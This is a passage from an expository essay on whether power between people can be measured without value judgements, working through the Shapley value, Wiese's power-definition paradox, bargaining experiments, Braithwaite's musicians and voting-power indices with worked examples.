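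This calculation used the result for two people to find the payoffs for three, and one can continue in the same way. Suppose we already know the payoffs in every group of fewer than n people. In a group of n, the condition says that

φᵢ(N) − φⱼ(N) = φᵢ(N∖j) − φⱼ(N∖i).

Both terms on the right belong to groups of n − 1 people, so we know them. This gives us the difference between any two payoffs in the larger group. We also know that all the payoffs in that group add up to the whole joint gain. Only one set of payoffs has those differences and that sum, so there can be at most one solution concept of this kind.

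It remains to show that the Shapley value meets the condition in groups of any size. A result by Hart and Mas-Colell, in *Potential, Value, and Consistency*, makes this easy. They proved that one can assign to every group a single number P, called its potential, such that each person's Shapley value is the amount by which the potential would fall if that person left. If j withdraws, i therefore loses

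[P(N) − P(N∖i)] − [P(N∖j) − P(N∖ij)],

where N∖ij is the group without either of them. Exchanging i and j leaves this expression the same, so j would lose just as much if i withdrew. In the game with four buyers, the potential is 4/5 for the whole group, 3/4 without one buyer, and 0 whenever the seller is missing. The loss is (4/5 − 0) − (3/4 − 0) = 1/20 for seller and buyer alike.

This proof does not require i and j to have similar resources or alternatives. An anonymous measure can give two people very different figures, as Dahl's formula did, but the withdrawal definition combined with the Shapley value cannot.

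### Washing-up and armed robbery

For a couple, the theorem means that each partner would lose half of their joint gain from living together if the other left. In the earlier example, the man would have 4 alone, the woman would have 2, and together they have 10. The Shapley value gives him 6 and her 4, so each would lose 2. If they shared the 10 equally, he would lose only 1 and she would lose 3, and he would have power over her. Wiese asks which actions would balance these losses, and answers that she has to do the washing-up, because she then has less to lose if they separate and he has more.

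Wiese also applies the definition to a robber who points a gun at someone. If the victim hands over a sum c, the robber gains c and the victim loses c, so together they gain nothing. If the victim refuses, the robber may injure him, which costs the victim i. The robber then has to fear prosecution for the injury, which costs him f. Without an agreement the robber therefore has −f and the victim has −i. The robber would lose c − (−f) = c + f if the agreement failed, and the victim would lose −c − (−i) = i − c. Setting the two losses equal gives

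c + f = i − c, and therefore c = (i − f)/2.

Suppose the injury is as bad for the victim as losing 500 euros, and the fear of prosecution is as bad for the robber as losing 100 euros. The robber then gets 200 euros, and each would be 300 euros worse off without the agreement. By the withdrawal definition, the victim has as much power over the robber as the robber has over him.

If the law becomes stricter and f rises to 300, the sum handed over falls from 200 to 100. But the amount each side would lose without the agreement, (i + f)/2, rises from 300 to 400. If the victim's loss measures the robber's power, then under the stricter law the robber has more power over the victim but gets half as much money.

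This example also uses an unusual meaning of withdrawal. In the glove game, a player who withdraws leaves with his glove. Wiese notes that the victim of a robbery cannot simply leave, so he treats a refusal to hand over the money as withdrawal. But the robber could leave, and then the victim would keep his money and have a payoff of 0. A victim who has handed over 200 euros would therefore be 200 better off without the robber, whereas the robber would be 200 worse off without the victim. The victim loses less from the other's withdrawal, so by the definition he has power over the robber. The same absurd result would follow for most slaves, who would be better off if their masters disappeared. To avoid it, an observer has to compare the robbery with a refusal to hand over the money while the robber still has his gun. This comparison doesn't require judging whether robbery is wrong, but it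 does require choosing a reference point, which the use of withdrawal was meant to make unnecessary.

### The power-definition paradox

Wiese concludes that saying who has power over whom requires value judgements. Comparing payoffs with a fair or normal situation requires a norm. Comparing them with withdrawal does not, but then both sides always have equal power. The stronger party's advantage appears instead in the terms of the relationship, such as the price of the glove, who washes up, or the sum that the robber gets. Calling these terms unfair is again a value judgement. Wiese calls this combination of balanced power in payoffs and a value-laden inequality of power in actions the power-definition paradox.

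Wiese also sees the equality of losses as a research programme. When a relationship seems unequal, a researcher can assume that each side would lose the same amount if the other withdrew, and then look for the actions that make this true, comparable to paying a price or doing the washing-up. He suggests applying this to parents and children, a king and his subjects, a bureaucrat and the people who need a permit, a master and a slave, and even God and humans.

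Wiese connects the unequal terms with Weber's definition of power as carrying through one's own will even against resistance. The buyer would prefer a price of 1/2 but pays 4/5, so the seller has overcome the buyer's resistance. But the seller would prefer 1 and doesn't get it because the buyer resists. Each has carried through part of what he wanted. One can say that the seller has carried through more only by measuring from some price in the middle.

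The paradox is less troubling if we separate the terms from the judgement of whether they are fair. Whatever they think is fair, people can establish that the glove sold for 4/5, or that the children play A's favourite game on two thirds of afternoons. They can also agree on how far an alternative has changed the terms. The children played A's favourite half of the time before C moved in and two thirds of the time afterwards. If nothing else changed, C's arrival accounts for the difference of 1/6. This resembles Dahl's comparison between what people do and what they would otherwise have done, and it doesn't require a view about whether children ought to take turns. But it measures only how much C's arrival helped A in her dealings with B. If A had always got more than her turn because she owned the only ball, the figure would not show it.

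### Is mutual dependence power?

One could reply to Wiese that what two people would lose without each other measures how much they need each other rather than power. Emerson's terms support this reply, since he calls the average of the two dependences the cohesion of a relationship and the difference between them the power advantage. In these terms, seller and buyer have a cohesion of 1/20 and neither has a power advantage. The robber and his victim have a cohesion of 300. This is a strange way to describe a robbery, but it isn't obviously false, since both badly want to avoid a failed agreement.

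If this reply is right, Wiese has shown only that one neutral measure, combined with one solution concept, can't detect an inequality, not that all talk of power-over is value-laden. Whoever makes the reply still has to provide a neutral measure that can detect it.

De Luca (2023), in *Power Relations in Game Theory*, separates mutual from one-sided influence by how much people act for one another's sake. Suppose a servant gives his master's payoff a weight of 0.6 in his decisions, and the master gives the servant's payoff a weight of 0.1. De Luca defines the "mutualism" between them as twice the smaller weight, or 0.2, and the "hierarchy" as the difference, or 0.5. These figures don't depend on anyone's idea of a fair master. But De Luca deliberately doesn't ask where the weights come from, so a devoted servant and a frightened one can get the same figure. The buyer and seller of a glove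 give no weight to each other's payoffs, so the hierarchy between them is 0 at any price.

A measure by Ben-Naim and Lorini (2014), in *Evaluating Power of Agents from Dependence Relations in Boolean Games*, gives a different result for the glove game. Each person has a goal that is either achieved or not. A person depends on B if everyone else together could not guarantee that person's goal without B's help, and B then has power over that person. For example, if Bill is the only mechanic in town, Mary depends on him to get her car repaired, so he has power over her. If the seller's goal is just to sell his glove, he does not depend on any one buyer, because three others could buy it. Each buyer depends on the seller. The seller therefore has power over each buyer and not the other way round, which matches intuition and requires no judgement about what price would be fair.

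This counts against the claim that power-over is always value-laden. But the measure is crude because it ignores price. It assigns the seller the same power over a buyer whether he charges 4/5 or almost nothing. The result also depends on which goals the observer assigns. For example, Mary may have power over Bill too, if his goal is to repair every car in town.

### Power as the capacity to impose sanctions

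In 1998, the economist Samuel Bowles proposed a definition of power that includes the inequality between the two parties. As quoted in *A mathematical theory of power* (De Luca, 2024), the definition is that A has power over B if A can influence B's actions in ways that further A's interests, by imposing or threatening sanctions on B, and B cannot do the same to A. Bowles presents these conditions as sufficient for power, so power may exist in other cases too.

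Bowles and his colleague Herbert Gintis use this kind of power to explain ordinary markets. In *Walrasian Economics in Retrospect*, they argue that market outcomes depend on dealings in which people exercise power "in the political sense". In *Power*, they show that such power can exist even in competitive markets when contracts are incomplete, leaving some important matters open. They also show that people can use it either for everyone's benefit or at the expense of those without power, so having it does not imply treating anyone unfairly.

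A contract can rarely specify how hard someone will work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an employer pays a worker 15 an hour, that she could earn only 10 elsewhere, and that the employer could replace her tomorrow with someone just as good. Dismissal would cost her 5 an hour, so the threat of it can make her work harder. If she threatens to leave, the employer has no reason to give her anything. A socialist and a libertarian can both see that this meets Bowles's condition, even if they disagree about whether 15 is a fair wage.

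The withdrawal definition also gives the employer power over the worker here, because he would lose nothing if she withdrew, while she would lose 5 an hour if he did. Using withdrawal as the reference point therefore does not guarantee that power is balanced. In the glove game, the balance also depended on the assumption that the price follows the Shapley value.

Bowles's definition is also difficult to apply, because someone has to decide what counts as a sanction. According to the encyclopedia article *Interpersonal Power*, withholding a reward is equivalent to imposing a penalty. If withholding counts as a sanction, the employer can sanction the worker, since dismissal withholds a wage. But the robber's victim can then sanction the robber too, by refusing to hand over his money, and in Wiese's model the threat of refusal keeps the sum below i. The robber would no longer meet Bowles's condition,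 which requires that his victim lack this capacity.

Someone could instead say that A sanctions B only if A makes B worse off than B would be if A did not exist. A robber who injures his victim does this, and he meets Bowles's condition if the victim can't fight back or report him. The employer does not meet the condition, because dismissing the worker only returns her to the 10 an hour she could have earned without him.

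People with opposed politics can apply either rule to the same case and get the same result, though they may well disagree about which rule identifies power. A libertarian will probably prefer the rule that excludes dismissal, and a socialist the rule that includes it, just as Carver and Hale disagreed about whether an employer who withholds a job is coercing anyone. But the libertarian and the socialist can agree that the employer can make this worker worse off than she is now, that she cannot do the same to him, and that he cannot make her worse off than if he had never hired her.

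## Where the equality comes from, and whether people bargain that way

Wiese's result depends on the Shapley value as well as on the withdrawal definition. Balanced power is a finding about people if the Shapley value describes how they really divide their gains, but it follows from an assumption if researchers use the value because it gives both sides' threats the same weight.

Wiese writes that the Shapley value rests on a "premise of equal bargaining power". The word "premise" suggests that this equality is assumed, but none of Shapley's four conditions refers to threats or withdrawal. Someone could accept those conditions for other reasons and be surprised that they make the losses equal. We can see how much depends on the rule by changing it while keeping the gloves and the definition the same.

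### Three rules for the same gloves

The nucleolus is another solution concept. *Comparing the nucleolus and the Shapley value of 3-player transferable utility games* (Dehez and Pacini, 2025) quotes a description of it as the choice of an arbitrator who wants to make the most dissatisfied group as little dissatisfied as possible. A group's dissatisfaction is the amount it could obtain by itself minus the amount its members get. After minimizing the largest dissatisfaction, the arbitrator minimizes the next largest, and so on.

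Suppose a seller has the only left glove, two buyers have a right glove each, and a pair is worth 1. The seller and the first buyer could make a pair by themselves, but all three people share the 1, so these two fall short by whatever the second buyer gets. That shortfall is their dissatisfaction. Likewise, the dissatisfaction of the seller and the second buyer is whatever the first buyer gets. The arbitrator can reduce both to 0 only by giving the buyers nothing, so the seller gets 1. If one buyer leaves, neither remaining person can make a pair alone, so the less satisfied one is whoever gets less. The arbitrator then gives each of them 1/2.

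The table compares this with the Shapley value and with an equal division among everyone present. (The calculations of losses are not in Dehez and Pacini's paper.)

| Rule | Seller gets | Each buyer gets | Seller's loss if one buyer withdraws | Buyer's loss if the seller withdraws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal division | 1/3 | 1/3 | −1/6 | 1/3 |
| Shapley value | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Nucleolus | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |

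By the withdrawal definition, whoever would lose less has power over the other. Under equal division, the seller has power over each buyer and would even gain if one of them left. Under the nucleolus, each buyer has power over the seller, even though she takes everything.

This last result is less absurd than it looks. The second buyer's presence doubles the seller's payoff from 1/2 to 1, so she has good reason to want him to stay. But he can't use her need of him to get a better price, because the other buyer would outbid him. With four buyers the oddity disappears, because the nucleolus gives the seller 1 whether there are four buyers or three. No one would then lose anything if anyone else withdrew, so power is balanced at zero.

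The same people with the same gloves can therefore have power in either direction, or none, depending on the rule. The table also shows that, under this definition, the seller has less power the more she gets, because anyone who gains more from a relationship has more to lose if it ends.

### Which rules keep the losses equal

The proof that the Shapley value balances power used Hart and Mas-Colell's potential, a number for each group from which one can calculate everybody's payoff. Hart (1994), in *The Harsanyi Value*, gives a recipe for it. If P(N) is the potential of a group N with n members and worth v(N), then

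P(N) = (1/n) × [v(N) + the sum of P(N∖i) over all members i],

where N∖i is the group without i, and the potential of a group with no members is 0. For a lone glove-holder the potential is 0. For the seller and one buyer it is (1 + 0 + 0)/2 = 1/2, and for two buyers it is 0. For all three people it is (1 + 1/2 + 1/2 + 0)/3 = 2/3. The seller's payoff is the amount by which the potential falls when she leaves, 2/3 − 0 = 2/3. Each buyer's is 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6.

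A rule keeps the losses equal if and only if it has a potential. Casajus and Huettner (2017) state this equivalence in their summary of earlier results in *Resolution of Solutions and the Multilinear Extension of Cooperative Games*. They credit part of it to Calvo and Santos (1997), whose *Potentials in Cooperative TU-Games* characterises all the rules that have a potential. Each of these rules is a version of the Shapley value. If one replaces each group's worth with the total that the rule would pay to that group, then applies the Shapley value to the new table, the result is the rule's own payoffs.

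Suppose a tax collector takes a tenth of everybody's Shapley value. The seller then gets 0.6 and each buyer 0.15. If one buyer leaves, the seller and the remaining buyer get 0.45 each, so the seller loses 0.6 − 0.45 = 0.15. A buyer would lose the same amount if the seller left. This rule keeps power balanced, but it does not divide the whole gain among the players. The Shapley value is the only member of the family that does both.

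Assuming full division and equal losses is therefore equivalent to assuming the Shapley value, so the theorem cannot provide evidence for either assumption.

### Leaving the group but not the market

A researcher has to choose more than the rule. The coalition functions in the glove examples rest on the assumption that outsiders' actions do not affect what a group can obtain. Casajus, Funaki and Huettner (2025), in *Balanced contributions, consistency, and value for games with externalities*, drop this assumption. In their example, four identical firms sell the same product and may form cartels, groups that set their output jointly. If there are k independent sellers, counting each cartel as one, each earns a profit of M/(k + 1)², where M depends on demand and costs.

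Let M be 3,600, an invented figure. With two sellers each earns 400, and with three each earns 225. Suppose firm 1 is on its own, firms 2 and 3 are a cartel, and firm 4 withdraws. If firm 4 closes, two sellers remain and firm 1 earns 400. But firm 4 may have only stopped negotiating and still be selling, either alone, in which case firm 1 earns 225, or as a member of the cartel, in which case firm 1 earns 400. Casajus and colleagues average over these last two cases, giving a weight of 1/3 to selling alone and 2/3 to selling in the cartel. Firm 1 then has 1/3 × 225 + 2/3 × 400, or about 342.

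Casajus and colleagues prove that, with withdrawal understood in this way, exactly one rule divides the whole gain and makes the losses equal, and that this rule extends the Shapley value. There are many other ways to remove a firm, but they adopt this one from earlier work, which chose it because it preserves properties of the Shapley value. That is a sensible way to extend a theory. But an observer who wants to know what firm 4 could do to firm 1 needs to know whether firm 4 would close or go on selling, and the mathematics cannot settle that. The robber example raised the same difficulty, because the victim could refuse to hand over the money but could not make the gun disappear.

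### Losses on a common scale

Calling two losses equal requires a scale on which both people's payoffs can be compared. Hart notes that the potential involves such a comparison, because all the players use the same number. With one seller and two buyers, the seller and either buyer would each lose 1/6 if the other withdrew. Suppose one buyer's payoffs are multiplied by ten and nothing else changes. He would then lose 10/6 if the seller withdrew, while the seller would still lose 1/6 if he did, so the seller now has power over him.

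If the payoffs were sums of money, this would be a mistake about units, like recording the buyer's payoffs in ten-cent coins and the seller's in euros. But payoffs may also represent how much people want things. An economist can find numbers that describe a person's choices, including choices between risks, and numbers ten times as large would describe them equally well. We therefore can't tell from the buyer's choices which numbers to compare with the seller's.

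Using money avoids the problem by assuming that people can transfer payoffs and that a euro counts the same whoever has it. Suppose a household and its cleaner would each lose fifty euros a week if they parted. Measured in euros, their power is balanced, even though the household would hardly notice the loss and the cleaner could not pay her rent. Emerson would probably not have called it balanced, because in his theory dependence also rises with how much a person wants what the other provides, and fifty euros measures this badly when one side is rich and the other is poor.

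In *Measuring Conflict and Power in Strategic Settings*, Rossi (2009) uses a common unit such as money where people can transfer payoffs. Where they cannot, he divides each person's payoff by the highest that person could get in any outcome, so that everyone's best outcome counts as 1. One can apply this to Wiese's couple, who have 10 together, while the man would have 4 alone and the woman 2. If neither will accept less than they would have alone, the man can get at most 8 and the woman at most 6. Under the Shapley value, each would lose 2 by separating. That is 2/8 of his best payoff and 2/6 of hers, and because he would lose the smaller fraction, he has power over her.

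This calculation gives the same answer whatever units one starts with, but it treats the two best outcomes as equally good for the people who get them. If the most one person could win was a house and the most the other could win was a bicycle, losing half the house would count as the same loss as losing half the bicycle. Someone might accept that assumption for a particular purpose, but it isn't an observation about either person.

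Hart describes a more elaborate procedure for cases where payoffs are not freely transferable. It gives each person a weight and calculates payoffs as if the weighted units were comparable. It then checks whether the weights match the rate at which one person's payoff can be exchanged for another's at that outcome. If they don't, one has to try other weights. Multiplying someone's payoffs by ten changes that person's weight correspondingly and leaves the final outcome unchanged.

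However, the weights represent what people can exchange, not how much the exchange matters to them. Suppose that, at the final outcome, taking a euro from a rich man lowers his payoff by 1 unit and giving it to a poor man raises the poor man's payoff by 10 units. The procedure then counts ten of the poor man's units as equal to one of the rich man's, so a euro again counts the same for both men. People who disagree about whether losing fifty euros is worse for the cleaner can all carry out the procedure, but its result does not show that the two losses are equally bad.

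A researcher can avoid the difficulty by reporting only that the two losses are equal in euros. That is neutral and may help predict wages or prices. But calling the two people's power balanced implies that only the loss in euros determines how strongly each person is tied to the other.

### Prediction or recommendation

Researchers have used the equality of losses both to predict what people will get and to recommend what they should get. Wiese reads most of his examples as predictions, but Casajus and colleagues describe balanced contributions as a fairness statement that makes the relationship between players equitable. On their reading, Wiese's attempt to measure power without a fairness norm has one built into its payoffs.

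For two people, equal losses mean that they split the gain from cooperating equally. Malawski's survey of the Shapley value, *Wartość Shapleya* (2008), explains why this seems natural. Each person should get at least what he could get alone. Both are equally indispensable to the remaining gain, so there is no basis for saying that one contributed more. Malawski adds that almost every well-known rule gives the same answer for two people. The main exceptions are rules that give the players unequal weights from the start and a rule that divides in proportion to what each could get alone.

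This is a reasonable argument about what is due to each person. It is incomplete as a prediction, because two equally indispensable people can differ in patience or bargaining skill. Suppose the man in Wiese's couple is so persistent that he gets three quarters of the gain of 4. He then has 4 + 3 = 7 and the woman has 2 + 1 = 3. He would lose 3 if they parted and she would lose 1, so by the withdrawal definition she has power over him, and his success in bargaining counts as dependence on her.

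The gap widens with more people. Malawski describes three strawberry growers, A, B and C, who would earn 900, 600 and 800 zlotys separately. A and B together could earn 1,800, and C, who owns the only van, could earn 2,000 with either of them. All three together could earn 3,200. The Shapley value gives A 1,100, B 950 and C 1,150. Malawski says they will divide the money this way if they agree to use the Shapley value. Without such an agreement, C could get anything from 800 to 1,400 without any grower or pair doing better by leaving. The amounts they could earn separately or in pairs limit C's share, but something else, such as habit, skill or an idea of fairness, has to settle it.

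The robbery shows why one should keep the two readings apart. In Wiese's model, the victim hands over 200 euros, halfway between the two sides' threats. This may be a reasonable guess about what robbers get, but nobody would say the robber ought to get that much.

### A pianist and a trumpeter

The philosopher Richard Braithwaite recommended a division based on threats. In *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher* (1955), he imagined two bachelors, Luke and Matthew, in neighbouring flats with thin walls. Luke plays the piano and Matthew plays the trumpet, and both can play only during the same hour each evening. Each man's first choice is to play alone, and his second is to listen to the other. Of the two remaining outcomes, Luke prefers silence to both playing at once, and Matthew prefers the reverse. The following payoffs fit these preferences.

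| What happens | Luke's payoff | Matthew's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Only Luke plays | 7 | 3 |
| Only Matthew plays | 4 | 10 |
| Neither plays | 2 | 1 |
| Both play | 1 | 2 |

Braithwaite concluded that out of every 43 evenings Luke should play on 17 and Matthew on 26. Matthew gets more because he minds the noise less, which gives him an advantage when either of them threatens to play regardless.

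His own argument was geometrical, but we can also work out the division from the table. If Luke plays on a fraction q of the evenings and Matthew on the rest, Luke's average payoff is 4 + 3q and Matthew's is 10 − 7q. With q = 17/43, Luke gets about 5.19 and Matthew about 7.23. Compared with both playing at once, Luke gains 4.19 and Matthew 5.23. These gains are equal if 8 of Luke's units count for as much as 10 of Matthew's.

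Changing either the starting point or the units changes the advice, even though Luke's and Matthew's preferences stay the same. If one of Luke's units counts as much as one of Matthew's and the noise is still the starting point, the men gain equally, 4.5 each, when each plays on half of the evenings. If the rate stays at 8 to 10 but the starting point is silence, Luke gets 26 evenings and Matthew gets 17, the reverse of Braithwaite's division.

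In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls denied that giving people shares according to their threat advantage is a conception of justice at all. He changed Braithwaite's example so that Matthew is a drummer who does not care whether Luke plays, and Luke is a violinist who wants to play sonatas. By the same reasoning, Matthew could drum whenever he liked. Rawls thought that this reasoning had obviously gone wrong and that it lacked a morally acceptable starting point. In his view, bargaining theory could not supply one, because it takes people's preferences and circumstances as they happen to be.

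For someone studying power, though, this may be a reason to study threat advantage. Rawls wanted principles that did not reward people for being able to intimidate others, while a researcher studying power wants to find out who has that ability. Whether Matthew would really get 26 evenings is a question about how trumpeters and pianists behave, and a researcher can report that he would, if that is the case, without thinking that he should.

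But to measure Matthew's power, a researcher still needs a baseline to compare his 26 evenings with. Using half of the evenings would bring in a fairness norm. To avoid that, the researcher could study other neighbours and try to estimate how many evenings Matthew would have obtained if he had hated the noise as much as Luke does. The difference would show how many evenings he gained from his tolerance of noise, which is a neutral finding about one source of his advantage.

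### Bargaining in exchange networks

Sociologists began to test such advantages in laboratories in the 1970s. Karen Cook and Emerson reported one of the first experiments in *Power, Equity and Commitment in Exchange Networks* (1978). Groups of four people bargained through computers from separate rooms, without at first knowing what their partners earned. In the unequal groups, one person could make valuable trades with any of the other three, whose trades with each other were worth much less. The people in this favoured position got better terms than their partners without knowing that they held it.

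Later in the session, Cook and Emerson told the subjects how unequal their earnings were. The favoured people then used their advantage less, perhaps because they felt uncomfortable about it or because their partners became less willing to accept bad terms. The advantage also shrank when people kept trading with the same partner instead of looking for better offers.

This is a serious problem for any rule that calculates payoffs from the coalition function alone. Telling people about each other's earnings did not change what any group could obtain by trading, so such a rule must predict the same division before and after. The Shapley value could have been right about one half of the session but not both. Predicting the change requires knowing something about what the subjects thought was fair, as Maschler had proposed by making the players' standard of fairness part of his measure.

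In *The Distribution of Power in Exchange Networks* (1983), Cook, Emerson, Mary Gillmore and Toshio Yamagishi asked whether the most central person in a network has the most power. In a line of five people, the third is the most central, but the second and fourth each have a neighbour at the end of the line who has no better partner. Cook and colleagues predicted that the second and fourth would have the most power, and their experiment supported the prediction.

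The Shapley value gives the same ranking. In a simplified version of the line, each person can trade once, with a neighbour, and each trade is worth 1. The second and fourth people get 19/30 each, or about 0.63. The middle person gets 0.30, and the people at the ends get about 0.22 each. (These figures are not from the experiment, which also allowed the less valuable trades.) The second and fourth people also come first in the competitive outcome, where they get 1 each and everybody else gets nothing. An experiment that only shows who is ahead therefore can't distinguish between the two predictions.

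### The middle of a three-person line

A line of three people is a better test. The person in the middle can trade once, with either neighbour, and the people at the ends cannot trade with each other. If a trade is worth 1, this is the game with one left glove and two right gloves. The Shapley value predicts that the middle person gets 2/3, and in the competitive outcome that person gets 1.

According to David Easley and Jon Kleinberg's textbook *Networks, Crowds, and Markets* (2010), the middle person got roughly 5/6 in one set of experiments, halfway between the two predictions. Competition between the ends reduced their share more than the Shapley value predicts, but not to zero. When two people bargain and neither has an alternative, they usually split the money about equally.

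These results let us apply the withdrawal definition to what people actually did. Each end person trades half of the time and gets 1/6 when they do, so their average payoff is 1/12. They would lose all of it if the middle person withdrew. If one end person withdrew, the middle person would have to split equally with the other, and her payoff would fall from 5/6 to 1/2. That loss of 1/3 is four times what an end person would lose if the middle person withdrew, so by the definition each end person has power over her.

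If the middle person gets m, she would lose m − 1/2 and each end would lose (1 − m)/2. These losses are equal only when m is 2/3. If m is lower, the middle person has power over the ends, and if it is higher, they have power over her. So the equality holds in this network only if people settle on the Shapley value, and in these experiments they apparently did not.

The definition finds an inequality without using any fairness norm, but in the opposite direction from the one we would expect. As in the glove game, the result is more intuitive once a trade is about to happen, because the middle person can turn to the other end if the person at one end refuses. If she refuses to trade, the person at that end loses the 1/6 they were about to get. But this loss would shrink if she demanded more, and it would be zero at the competitive price, even though that is when the people at the ends would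 complain the most.

### When a better alternative matters

Wiese's couple differ in what each would have alone, which bargaining theorists call an outside option. The Shapley value gives each person his or her outside option plus half of the remaining gain, a rule known as "split the difference". In *An Outside Option Experiment* (1989), Ken Binmore, Avner Shaked and John Sutton compared it with "deal me out", under which people divide the whole sum equally unless one of them could do better by leaving, in which case that person gets just enough to stay.

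The two rules can give quite different results. Suppose two people are dividing £7, and one could leave and take £2 while the other would get nothing. Splitting the difference gives the first person £4.50, which is her £2 plus half of the remaining £5. "Deal me out" gives her only £3.50, half of the total, because that is already more than she would get by leaving. If she could leave with £4 instead, the first rule gives her £5.50 and the second gives her £4.

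Binmore and colleagues found that "deal me out" described their subjects' agreements better. This need not mean that the subjects cared about equality. A selfish person can also ignore the other side's threat to leave for £2 if the other side has been offered £3.50. An outside option then affects the terms only when it is good enough to take.

If the couple bargain like this, the withdrawal definition works much better. Neither would have more than 5 alone, so they split the 10 equally. The man has less to lose from separating than the woman, so he has power over her, as Wiese originally thought. But the equal split is now a prediction about the couple rather than a fairness norm. If the amount he would have alone rises to 6, he gets 6 and she gets 4. He would lose nothing by separating and she would lose 2, so he still has power over her.

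The laboratory subjects bargained with strangers over small sums, and a couple who have lived together for ten years may behave differently. But the argument about neutrality only requires that some predictable way of bargaining leaves the losses unequal, because an observer can then measure the inequality in money without deciding what either person deserves. The balance in Wiese's paradox comes from his choice of the Shapley value, so it can't show that a neutral comparison of losses must yield equal power.

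### Norms that people have and norms that are right

The experiments are evidence that ideas of fairness influence bargaining, but not that everyone has the same idea. People with no alternatives tend to divide equally. The same people may accept a 1/6 share when a rival is waiting, and may demand more once they learn what others earn. An observer can record these ideas of fairness and their effects without endorsing them, just as a linguist can record rules of grammar she doesn't follow.

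Such norms can also change quickly. In *Focal Points and Bargaining* (1993), Binmore and three colleagues had subjects practise against computers that steered different groups towards different agreements. The subjects then bargained with one another, and afterwards tended to describe as fair the kind of agreement their own group had reached. A lifetime in a village with one landlord presumably shapes people's sense of fairness more than half an hour with a computer does.

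Observers can agree on what such a norm is without agreeing that it is right. If everyone in a three-person network thinks the middle person's proper share is 5/6, they may think so because she has always been able to get it. Someone who thinks the fair share is 1/2 can agree with every observation and still reject 5/6 as the standard for judging her share.

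## Counting votes and options equally

One way to measure power without relying on anyone's idea of fairness is to list the possibilities and weight them equally. Researchers have done this with the ways a vote could go and the options open to a person. These counts look neutral because making them requires no opinion about which proposals or options are good.

### Three voters and two indices

Suppose A has 50 shares in a company, B has 49 and C has 1. Each share carries one vote, and a proposal needs 51 votes to pass. A can pass a proposal with B, C or both, but B and C can't pass one without A, because they have only 50 votes between them. B's 49 votes are therefore no more use than C's single vote.

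The Banzhaf measure is the probability that a voter is decisive, meaning that the proposal passes if he votes for it and fails if he votes against it. The calculation treats all combinations of the other voters' votes as equally likely, as if each of them tossed a coin. The measure is named after John Banzhaf, who published it in 1965, but *Myths and Meanings of Voting Power* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2000) points out that the statistician Lionel Penrose had proposed essentially the same measure in 1946. In the example, A is decisive unless B and C both vote no, which happens in one of four combinations, so his figure is 3/4. B is decisive only if A votes yes and C votes no, so his figure is 1/4, as is C's.

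In 1954, Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik proposed a different index, which applies the Shapley value to voting. If the voters declare their support one after another, and all orders are equally likely, a voter's index is the probability that his votes bring the total up to 51.

If a coalition is worth 1 when it can pass a proposal and 0 when it can't, the shareholders have the same coalition function as three people who hold one glove each, one left and two right. A corresponds to the person with the left glove, so the index is 2/3 for A and 1/6 each for B and C.

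Both indices are anonymous and weight every possibility equally, but they count different possibilities. The table shows how likely each combination of B's and C's votes is under the two rules.

| Who votes yes besides A | All combinations equally likely | All orders equally likely | Is A decisive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1/4 | 1/3 | No |
| B only | 1/4 | 1/6 | Yes |
| C only | 1/4 | 1/6 | Yes |
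| B and C | 1/4 | 1/3 | Yes |

If all orders are equally likely, A is as likely to come first as second or third, so B and C are on the same side more often than with coin tosses. This might suit proposals that tend to please everybody or nobody, while coin tosses might suit voters who decide separately. But neither pattern follows from the idea of treating possibilities equally.

The two rules give fairly similar figures with three voters, but not in a large electorate. If a million and one people have one vote each and the majority wins, each person's Shapley-Shubik index is about one in a million. If people vote by coin toss instead, each person has about a one in 1,250 chance of being decisive, which happens when the other million votes tie.

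The rules also disagree about whether B and C would gain by always voting together. They would then have 50 votes against A's 50, nothing could pass without both sides, and both rules would give each side 1/2. B and C previously had a combined Shapley-Shubik index of 1/3, so by that index they have gained. Their Banzhaf figures already added up to 1/2. (Wiese gives the same figures for two right-glove holders who merge.)

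Felsenthal and Machover think the Banzhaf measure is about what they call I-power, the ability to affect whether a proposal passes, while the Shapley-Shubik index is about P-power, a voter's expected share of a prize that the winners divide. They do not treat the orders as a description of how people vote, and note that Shapley and Shubik called them "a convenient conceptual device". On this view, shareholders deciding on a merger should use the Banzhaf figure of 3/4, and parties dividing up ministries should use the Shapley-Shubik figure of 2/3.

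This removes part of the conflict, but the size of A's prize is still in doubt. Widgrén and Napel (2002), in *The Power of a Spatially Inferior Player*, argue that B and C are powerless in the same three-person game because A can play them off against each other. A would then get the whole prize, as in the competitive outcome of the glove game.

### Ignoring what voters want

Neither index depends on what the voters want. Napel and Widgrén (2003), in *Power Measurement as Sensitivity Analysis*, defend this when the aim is to judge a constitution. The governments' current opinions should not affect which voting weights in the European Union's Council of Ministers are considered equitable, because an election can replace a social democratic minister with a conservative one without changing the voting rules. An index calculated without using preferences measures the power the rules give each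 country, whoever governs it.

The political scientists Geoffrey Garrett and George Tsebelis wanted to understand what the European Union actually decides. They complained that power indices "exclude variables that ought to be in a political analysis", such as preferences and strategies (quoted in Napel and Widgrén). The statistician Andrew Gelman and his co-authors also objected that such indices misdescribe actual voting power.

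The three shareholders show how misleading the indices can be. Suppose each of them still votes yes half of the time, but A and B no longer decide independently. C's vote remains independent of theirs. These are the probabilities of being decisive:

| How A and B vote | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Always on opposite sides | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Always on the same side | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0 |

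If A and B are enemies, C decides the result whenever A votes yes, and is decisive twice as often as B. If A and B are allies, C never affects the result. Klößner and Schmidtchen (2013) define three measures of power that all agree with the Banzhaf measure when votes are uncorrelated, but not when they are correlated.

A slight leaning can matter even more. If each person in the electorate of a million and one votes yes with a probability of 51% instead of 50%, the chance that one vote decides the result falls from one in 1,250 to far less than one in a billion billion.

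The usual reply is that such facts are temporary, and a constitution should not depend on them. That is convincing if A and B merely dislike each other this year. But suppose five people decide by majority, and three of them belong to a religious group that has voted together for generations. If we model each vote as a coin toss, each person is decisive with probability 3/8. In practice, because the three vote together, the other two are never decisive. Someone who hopes the division will fade may want to ignore it when writing the rules, but the two outsiders will probably say that the rules leave them without power. They can agree on the arithmetic and still disagree about whether a constitution should ignore the division.

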